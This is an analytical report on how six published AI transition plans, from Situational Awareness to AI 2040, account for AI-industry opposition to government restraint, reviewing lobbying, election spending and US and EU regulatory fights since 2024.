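# How published AI transition plans model industry opposition to state restraint

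## The six plans, and what it means for a government to be independent of the AI industry

AI transition plans are published accounts of how humanity could get through the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Most of the plans call for governments to impose restraint on AI developers, meaning a binding measure that stops, caps or slows work on more capable AI. According to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), these developers include many of the world's largest companies, which have made AI their core business at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Companies with that much at stake will probably resist restraint, and whether it survives their resistance depends on how independent the government is of them. A government is independent in this sense if it can in practice adopt a policy that the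 AI industry opposes, carry it out and keep it.

### The plans

Six such texts appeared between June 2024 and July 2026. The earliest is Situational Awareness, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have its own project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level in all areas), and that the leading labs will "voluntarily" merge into it. The government would take control of the race in order to win it, not to halt it. Aschenbrenner calls the main claim "not normative, but descriptive", but also argues at length that the project is the only sane option, so the text is both a forecast and a recommendation. By September 2024 Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to a biographical note at the Stanford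 Digital Economy Lab (2024).

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, followed in October 2024. It recommends a three-phase plan to policymakers. First, countries pass laws and set up institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Then international bodies protect that ban from geopolitical rivalry. Once those protections are in place, scientists work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

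Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, published Keep the Future Human on 5 March 2025. It too is a recommendation. Aguirre wants people to use their governments to take control of AI development, closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence while companies keep building AI tools. The measures on the Keep the Future Human website include tracking computing power, setting hard caps on it, and holding developers of the riskiest systems strictly liable.

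AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, came out a month later, on 3 April 2025. It is a forecast written as a story, and it belongs among these plans because of what it predicts about the relationship between a government and a leading AI company. When they announced it, Kokotajlo and Lifland said it showed what the team thought the future would look like, though with a good deal of uncertainty. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

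The plan closest to a draft law comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty, with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans large training runs and dangerous AI research, potentially for decades. A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and has the same form. Under it, each signatory state must not develop superintelligence and must prevent others from doing so.

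The newest plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled Plan A, from July 2026. Most of the AI 2027 team wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, and they label it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In their scenario, the US and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox summarise its core as a verified deal to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread the change over many years, perhaps a decade, rather than one.

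### Compute, and why a few chip suppliers matter

Much of this depends on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A compute cap is a legal limit on the FLOP a developer may use. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. In a brief for US lawmakers, ControlAI sets the threshold for a training licence at 10^25. Aguirre's worked example in *Keep the Future Human* limits training to 10^27 FLOP and running a model to 10^20 FLOP per second. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would exceed the first of these training limits but not the other two. Governments can hope to enforce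 such limits because training at this scale takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which can be counted. Few firms can make them, and factories in Taiwan do most of the fabrication and packaging, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, auditors at data centres and chip factories would let the US government be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are in sites it can inspect, and would give China similar assurance. Having so few suppliers makes chips easier to control, but it also means that governments cannot easily do without those firms.

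### Influence with and without lobbyists

Industry opposition means effort by AI developers, chip makers, cloud firms or their investors to prevent, weaken, delay or undo restraint. Its most familiar form is lobbying, in which companies, or people they pay, try to persuade legislators and officials directly. Lobbying can lead to regulatory capture, where industry influence makes policy serve private interests at the public's expense. Structural power requires no such effort. A firm has it when the government treats the firm gently because it depends on the firm's investment, jobs, tax revenue or technology.

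Three older works of political economy underlie these terms. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because they can use it to keep competitors out. That idea fits licensing fairly well, since large incumbents can afford the paperwork, but it fits a ban badly, because a cap low enough to stop the next big model would affect the incumbents first.

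Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the companies would be better organised than the people a cap protects. Small groups organise easily when each member has a lot at stake. Large groups whose members each have little at stake mostly don't organise, since each member can leave the work to the others. In an invented example, a cap costs five companies $10 billion each and is worth $300 to each of 330 million residents, so the residents gain about twice what the companies lose. But each company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any resident has a reason to write even one letter.

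Charles Lindblom, in *Politics and Markets* (1977), described the privileged position of business. Owners decide whether to invest and hire. A government cannot simply order them to, but voters blame it when they don't, so officials protect business confidence without being asked. With AI, governments may depend on companies more for technology than for jobs. A defence ministry that uses one company's models has its own reason to keep that company healthy.

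The most useful study of the channels of influence in AI policy specifically is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The harm can lie in a rule's content, its enforcement or the set-up of the institutions that make and apply it. They list 15 mechanisms of influence in five families, and they asked policy experts in 17 interviews which ones mattered in practice.

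| Family | What companies do | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 (selected mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Lobby and meet officials; stall procedures | Advocacy 13; procedural obstruction 1 |
| Incentive shaping | Give to campaigns; hire former officials; make threats | Donations and gifts 4; private threats 0 |
| Information capture | Frame the problem; withhold or select facts; flood officials with comments | Agenda-setting 15; information management 9; information overload 1 |
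| Cultural capture | Benefit from shared identity, social ties and prestige | Status 7 |
| Indirect capture | Work through universities, media, auditors, standards bodies and the public | Academic capture 10; media capture 7 |

Little of this involves money changing hands. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly argue against regulation by saying the United States must win an AI arms race with China, and that they like to move the discussion into technical detail, where they know more than the officials do. One former congressional staffer compared this to debating the military with the military's own statistics. Others described politicians who want to be near a "cool tech CEO". Interviewees disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry. Some said it was not a big problem yet, while others expected it to grow once there were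 rules to interpret.

A majority feared that the outcome would be regulation that is too weak, or no regulation at all. Only three raised Stigler's worry about rules that shut out competitors, and one of them thought it did not apply when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

The researchers held the interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people in the United States, and approached nobody then working at a company that develops general-purpose models. The counts record which channels policy people noticed but don't measure how well any channel works, and they will understate channels that leave few traces. No interviewee thought that companies were trying to reshape the governance structures themselves, but the interviews predate the industry's big campaigns for preemption, in which a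 weak national law overrides those of individual states. Wei and colleagues count preemption as a form of such reshaping.

The public-interest condition in their definition also makes it hard to apply to restraint. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and many people sincerely think that a halt would do more harm than good, so calling the defeat of a compute cap "capture" assumes that the cap was in the public interest, which is disputed. Whether a government *could* keep a cap that the industry opposes is a narrower question that one can ask without deciding whether the cap is wise. Independence also doesn't require officials to shut companies out. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable because so much of the expertise is in the industry.

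The other gap is structural power. Wei and colleagues exclude outcomes that arise without industry influence, even if the industry benefits. If a finance minister drops a cap for fear that data centres will move abroad, and no company has said anything, their definition does not count this as capture, although the cap is gone. They come closest to addressing structural power in a footnote on companies that invest in legislators' home districts, a subject that did not come up in the interviews.

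### Four questions for each plan

Taken together, these ideas suggest four questions that one can put to any of the six texts.

1. Do the authors name industry opposition, and how strong do they think it is? Listing costs to industry does not count as naming opposition. Neither does remarking that political will is missing, political will being the readiness of leaders to adopt a costly measure, since leaders may lack it simply because they are unconvinced.
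2. At which stage could opposition act? Companies can fight the adoption of a measure, its application or its survival. A firm that loses the vote can still work on the regulator, and after that on the next election.
3. What in the plan counters it? A provision can help here even if its authors meant it for something else. Foreign inspectors in a data centre are there to catch a rival state cheating, but they also make it harder for the domestic agency to look away.
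4. What still works if the government is not independent?

The answers to the first question are the least certain. If a plan never mentions lobbying, a reader cannot tell from that alone whether its author overlooked it or considered it and left it out, perhaps thinking it reasonable for a plan to assume political will. The answer to the fourth question depends only on how the proposed measures would work, not on what the author had in mind.

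### Three degrees of failure

"Not independent" covers too much to be useful as it stands, so it helps to separate three degrees. Suppose a parliament is debating a cap of 10^26 FLOP on training runs. The cap would take effect in six months, and a new Compute Office would enforce it. The country's largest developer, call it Oxbow, is preparing a run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. (All of this is invented.)

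The mildest degree is dilution, in which restraint passes late or in weakened form. Oxbow's lobbyists cannot defeat the bill, but they delay it for a year and persuade a committee to raise the cap to 2 × 10^26, which makes the run legal. The country still has a cap and an office that counts chips, so a later parliament can lower the cap without starting from nothing.

In captured implementation, the rule stands, but the body that applies it follows the industry's wishes. This time parliament passes the bill unchanged and on schedule. The Compute Office has no engineers of its own, so it recruits from Oxbow and relies on Oxbow's own reports of its compute use. Oxbow files its run as two projects, each using 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the cap, and the office accepts the filing. Anyone who reads the statute book will think the policy worked, which makes this failure harder to spot than dilution.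 The regulator's design therefore matters a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says the unresolved issues for a proposed US body include who would pay for it and whether its access to frontier models would be guaranteed or left to each lab's discretion. Proposals modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, assume that the industry pays.

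The last degree is an alliance of state and firms, in which the government shares the companies' aim and itself opposes restraint. The president believes that Oxbow's next model will decide a rivalry with a neighbouring power. The government blocks the bill, gives Oxbow public land and electricity for the training run, and sues provinces that try to pass their own caps. Whether Oxbow encouraged the president's belief or the president reached it alone makes no difference to the fate of the cap. Any restraint has to come from people the president does not command, such as judges, provincial governments, voters or other states. A better-funded Compute Office, the obvious remedy for captured implementation, would achieve little here because the president appoints its director.

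## What AI companies and investors have done to influence regulation since 2024

Oxbow is fictional, but real AI companies have fought over bills since 2024, mostly in the United States. They have hired lobbyists, funded election campaigns and warned that talent would leave, with mixed results.

### Lobbying in Washington

The best-known figure for AI lobbying comes from *Generative Influence*, which Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) wrote for the campaign group Public Citizen. They searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, and found that 3,570 lobbyists reported such work at least once in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. That was a rise from 11% to 26% of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring, when each lobbyist is counted once per client.

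These figures are a rough measure of lobbying by AI companies, because a single mention of AI in a year of filings is enough for a lobbyist to count. The big clients include Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, which mostly buy AI rather than build it, and a hospital group might want stricter rules for its suppliers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 31 clients with the most lobbyists. The data show only that lobbying grew while Congress failed to act, which doesn't establish Tanglis and O'Grady's claim that the surge has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI".

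In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, about the same as in earlier years. By the second quarter, Anthropic alone was spending more than the chip maker Nvidia (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

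Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts first-quarter lobbying spending by 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations at $20 million. That is a tiny amount for companies of this size. They could spend many times as much if a bill threatened their main business, so current spending is a poor guide to how they would respond to a compute cap.

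### Money in the 2026 elections

The industry put far more money into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

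Leading the Future, the larger of two opposed networks spending money on AI politics, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). By April 2026, the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Its aims included punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

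The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit, on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, $50.2 million of it to help Democrats. The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, Public First spent about $15 million in support, and Bores lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election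 bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The industry's spending may have helped punish one legislator, but it did not put an opponent of regulation in the seat.

After that the networks grew cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table lists the New York primary and the main November contests, with amounts reported by Sataua and White.

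| Contest | AI-linked spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
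| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout conceded in November |
| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz; Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |
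| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

In South Carolina the winner, Annie Andrews, attacked Graham over the money with the nickname "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a lower figure for the AI money behind Graham, nearly $4.1 million. Stan also reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that night, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

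Win rates make the spending look more effective than it was. During the primaries, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won and only one had lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs reach similar rates by spreading small sums across races their candidates were going to win anyway. The November defeats are also weak evidence of the spending's effect. Most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, and some would have lost with no AI money on either side.

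The spending can still be useful to the donors when election results go against them. White thinks the payments in safe seats buy or reward loyalty, and that the crypto networks' leverage in Congress depends on lawmakers being afraid of them. Election results don't show whether a member of Congress has quietly dropped an AI bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was.

### SB 1047

The first big test was California's SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down fully, and a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

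OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that such regulation belonged at the federal level and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. The next month Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, dropped the proposed regulator, removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI stayed opposed. Prominent academics and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it.

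The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

The August amendments clearly diluted the bill, as a comparison of one company's requests with the author's changes shows. The veto is harder to interpret. Newsom may have believed his stated reason, and he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month. But a year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold, which suggests that model size was not his main objection. That law omitted the shutdown requirement and the bar on release. Newsom also counted the leading companies in the state when he explained the veto, so he was at least aware of what the state could lose,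 whether or not anyone had lobbied him.

### The attempts at federal preemption

Congress passed no general AI law, so the states became the main regulators, and the industry's main federal goal became stopping them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known it contained the ban. Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that a ten-year ban was too blunt.

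In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied a version of the ban to federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, and a compromise on a shorter ban failed. Cruz then joined the 99 to 1 vote on 1 July 2025 to remove the provision, so the margin overstates the Senate's opposition to the ban. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and also failed.

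President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the order worked mainly as a threat. Trump kept pressing for a federal framework during 2026 (Jenkins, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026).

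Congress refused the industry preemption at least twice in one year, and much of the resistance came from governors and attorneys general. The White House, by contrast, was close to the alliance of state and firms described in the previous section. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then the president's main adviser on AI. But Trump also believed that the country had to beat China, and may have wanted preemption without prompting from companies.

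### Three state laws

Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed up to Europe's code of practice or a federal testing agreement as already compliant. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote.

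New York's RAISE Act changed more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Industry groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores while the bill was on her desk. Hochul signed it in December, on condition that the legislature rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on risky deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much stricter than California's. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has begun to register developers and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027,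 so the federal campaign had not stopped it by the time of publication.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had dropped the same idea the year before. A company that wins a concession in one state may have to win it again in the next, which helps explain why the industry wants a single federal rule.

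The three laws show that state governments have some independence. All three passed while the industry's largest political network was campaigning against state rules, and New York's and Illinois's passed while the White House was too. But in New York, Governor Hochul removed the one provision that could have kept a model off the market. She had a respectable reason, since matching California spares companies from following two sets of rules, though lobbyists also wanted her to match it.

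### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic has supported several of the rules that other companies fought, but safety advocates thought its own draft bill was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports. Anthropic had been circulating the confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

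Anthropic's draft shows where a company that favours regulation would put the burden of proof, though it doesn't yet show anything about Congress, which can ignore it. Under a licensing system, the developer has to make its case before going ahead, whereas under the draft the government has to make the case for stopping it. Officials with few engineers of their own would need evidence of imminent catastrophe, and much of that evidence would be inside the company. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described this information problem, which here would apply even if nobody lobbied the officials.

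### The delay of the EU's AI Act

In Europe, the order of events suggests that industry pressure influenced the European Commission's proposal to delay parts of the AI Act, but does not prove that it was decisive. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause key parts of the act for two years. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, with a longer delay for AI built into regulated products.

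The official explanation for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, which was true. Several member states also wanted a delay. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is harsher and argues that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. It also cites work that found successive drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose models growing weaker, until protections for human rights became optional. The companies got much of what they had asked for, but the delay might have happened without their letter.

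### Telling influence from agreement

Birhane and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to catalogue this kind of activity. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring research and hyping technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a pool the researchers had collected themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article independently, then settled disagreements by discussion.

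The researchers found 249 instances of capture. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and what they call "elusion of law", in which companies disregard or misread existing rules on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition. Forty-nine articles contained an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

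The paper is useful for identifying tactics, but its counts are not robust. Before discussion, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected and in 3% of the Reuters ones, so the way they chose articles greatly affects the result. Their search of Reuters headlines used words like "antitrust" and the names of large companies, which probably raised the number of stories about lawbreaking. Birhane and colleagues say that the study is mainly descriptive and that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

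A deeper problem with one of the mechanisms, "government adopting industry framing", is that it doesn't separate industry influence from views officials already held. A minister who says in a speech that red tape is driving start-ups abroad may have heard this from a lobbyist, or may have believed it for 20 years. A newspaper report of the speech looks the same either way, so the study would count both cases as capture.

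Better evidence would show that an official's position or a text moved closer to what a company wanted after the company had asked for the change. The amendments to SB 1047 meet this test. Newsom's veto and Trump's executive order don't, since both men could have made the same decision without being lobbied. Even evidence that clearly meets the test shows influence rather than capture, because the company's suggestion may have improved the bill. The test also can't detect measures that legislators never proposed because they expected a fight.

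### Governments that overruled AI companies

The US government has also shown that it can badly hurt AI companies. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

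A government that the industry had fully captured would not treat a leading developer this way. But the government used its power to remove a company's safety limits, so the episode is weak evidence of whether it would use that power to impose restraint. The episode also shows that the government depends somewhat on the company's models, since Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Officials who need that long to stop using one supplier will hesitate to shut down all of them.

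Chip export controls are closer to restraint. Since October 2022 the United States has barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China, against the company's wishes and at great cost to it. When the Trump administration extended the limits in April 2025 to the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, Nvidia announced a charge of $5.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person, and in July the administration reversed the decision. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in China in return for 25% of the revenue. The controls have survived for four years, which is evidence that the government can act independently of the industry, but they have weakened since Nvidia gained direct access to the president.

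The industry's divisions have helped regulators too. Anthropic supports tighter chip controls and backed SB 53, and the two super PAC networks spent much of their money fighting each other. These divisions probably wouldn't last if a government proposed to stop the next generation of models. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much they should have to disclose, but both make their money by training larger models, so a strict cap would hurt both.

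### How mild the tested measures were

None of the laws reviewed here halts or slows AI development. The state laws in force or about to take effect require developers to publish documents, report incidents and, in Illinois, hire auditors. The California and New York legislatures each voted to bar the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but California's governor vetoed the bill and New York's governor had the provision removed. Of the measures reviewed, these two are the closest to what the six plans propose, but two cases are too few to establish a general rule.

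There is also almost no evidence yet on whether industry has captured the agencies that implement state AI laws. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws start a year later. Nobody knows how the agencies will respond when a large developer files a report with little substance, or whether they will have staff who can recognise one.

Companies would fight a compute cap harder than they fight reporting deadlines, but voters might also pay more attention to it, and the data-centre votes suggest that many of them are unwilling to side with the industry. SB 53 starts to apply when a developer trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and mainly requires paperwork, whereas MIRI's draft agreement would forbid training runs a hundredth of that size.

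## Situational Awareness: companies expected to join a government project

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take over the building of superintelligence and the leading AI companies to join in. He proposes no compute cap for companies to oppose, and because he expects them to join, there is little room for fights like those over the California and New York safety bills. Government independence matters later, when officials want to slow down a project they run jointly with the companies.

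### Why a takeover, and when

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins by extending past trends in computing power and algorithms, and finds it "strikingly plausible" that AI models will be able to do the work of AI researchers by 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies of these models, which might make ten years of algorithmic progress in one. Superintelligence would follow by the end of the decade.

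Aschenbrenner then argues that superintelligence would decide wars. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage.

Aschenbrenner doubts that companies could guard an AI model powerful enough to be a weapon. A finished model is a file, and China could steal it. Precautions that slow research by 10% would put a company behind its rivals, so each has a reason to skimp on them, although the country would be better off if all of them took the precautions. One security expert estimated that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal the model if it made the theft its top priority. Aschenbrenner also thinks that no chief executive should command such a weapon alone, and that ordinary regulation would be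 too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week.

After giving reasons why the government should step in, Situational Awareness uses precedent to argue that it will. In March 2020 Congress went from ignoring Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP on it within weeks. In 1941 a US committee ignored a British report on the atomic bomb for months, but the full effort began that December. In the paper's scenario, a frightening AI demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs would change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. The few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site by about 2028.

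Neither precedent is much evidence about industry opposition. Much of the Covid money went to businesses, and in 1941 there was no commercial nuclear industry to take over. With AI, the government would take control of the most valuable product of some very rich companies.

### The defence-contractor model

Aschenbrenner doesn't rule out outright nationalisation, but in the Situational Awareness chapter on the government project he predicts "a more suave orchestration". The arrangement might resemble the Department of Defense's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Defence contracts, or a joint venture between cloud companies, AI labs and the government, would make AGI "functionally a project of the national security state". Congress would supply trillions of dollars for chips and power, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials. In a footnote, he concedes that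 private companies would have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since they make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a complete one.

*Situational Awareness* says Western labs "might more-or-less 'voluntarily' agree to merge in the national effort", much as they "voluntarily" made commitments to the White House in 2023. The quotation marks around "voluntarily" are in the original, so Aschenbrenner evidently expects some pressure. The comparison is weak. In 2023 the companies promised things like safety testing and watermarks, with no penalty for breaking those promises, and gave up no ownership and little revenue. In a merger they would lose control of their main asset.

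*Situational Awareness* names no law that would compel a company that refused to join. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, under which the executive can make companies accept contracts it considers necessary for national defence and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. The government might use these powers to monopolise what frontier training needs, in effect banning private training runs without passing a ban. A company that knew this might sign voluntarily to avoid being compelled.

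The companies would also gain a lot, although Aschenbrenner doesn't present the arrangement as a bargain. Public money would pay for the data centres, and the intelligence agencies would help protect the companies' secrets. Once the danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian applications. His example is Boeing, which built long-range bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

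### What takes the place of opposition

In his account of the project, Aschenbrenner doesn't mention lobbying or consider whether shareholders would resist a merger. He mostly discusses investors as people who will pay for data centres. He comes closest to the subject when he calls almost all other "politicking" by AI labs and in AI governance a "sideshow" compared with whether the project will be competent.

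Aschenbrenner complains that the companies reject even basic security measures that require any sacrifice, and that commercial interests beat the national interest whenever the two conflict. But he expects the conflict to stop mattering once officials understand what AI can do, because national security will then override everything else. He also describes a race that the companies and the government both want to win. The companies have no reason to lobby against most of what he proposes, and they also want some of it, such as easier permits for power plants and data centres.

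Situational Awareness cites the export controls on Nvidia's chips to show that the United States will impose costs of hundreds of billions of dollars on American investors for the sake of security. That was a fair point in June 2024, but the government later loosened the controls after lobbying by Nvidia, so the example now counts against the paper's argument. Officials may have had other reasons for relenting, and this is only one case, but the national security argument still applied and did not settle the matter.

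### How the project could fail

If companies weakened the plan rather than blocking it, they would probably accept the money and bargain over the conditions. Aschenbrenner wants them to vet and monitor their researchers, cut their data centres off from outside networks, and limit researchers' freedom to leave. These measures make hiring harder and slow research. He expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", though he blames officials for that, not companies. A weakened project might leave the United States with larger data centres that were still easy to steal from.

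Under captured implementation, the project would formally match Aschenbrenner's description, but the officials in charge would depend on the companies' judgement. His account of the staffing makes this likely. He writes that he probably knows, directly or through someone else, everyone who could plausibly run the project, and he expects the same small San Francisco circle to move to the secure site. Any competent project would need these people's expertise. But an official who asked whether the next model was safe would be asking people who had spent years trying to build it, some of whom might still own shares in the companies.

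The project in Situational Awareness is itself an alliance of state and firms, so such an alliance would hardly count as a failure of the plan. The government and the companies would want the same thing, so the money, land and electricity would keep coming. This kind of plan works better than any other when the government agrees with the industry. But because they would share the same goal, the plan would be a poor safeguard if the government needed to stop the project.

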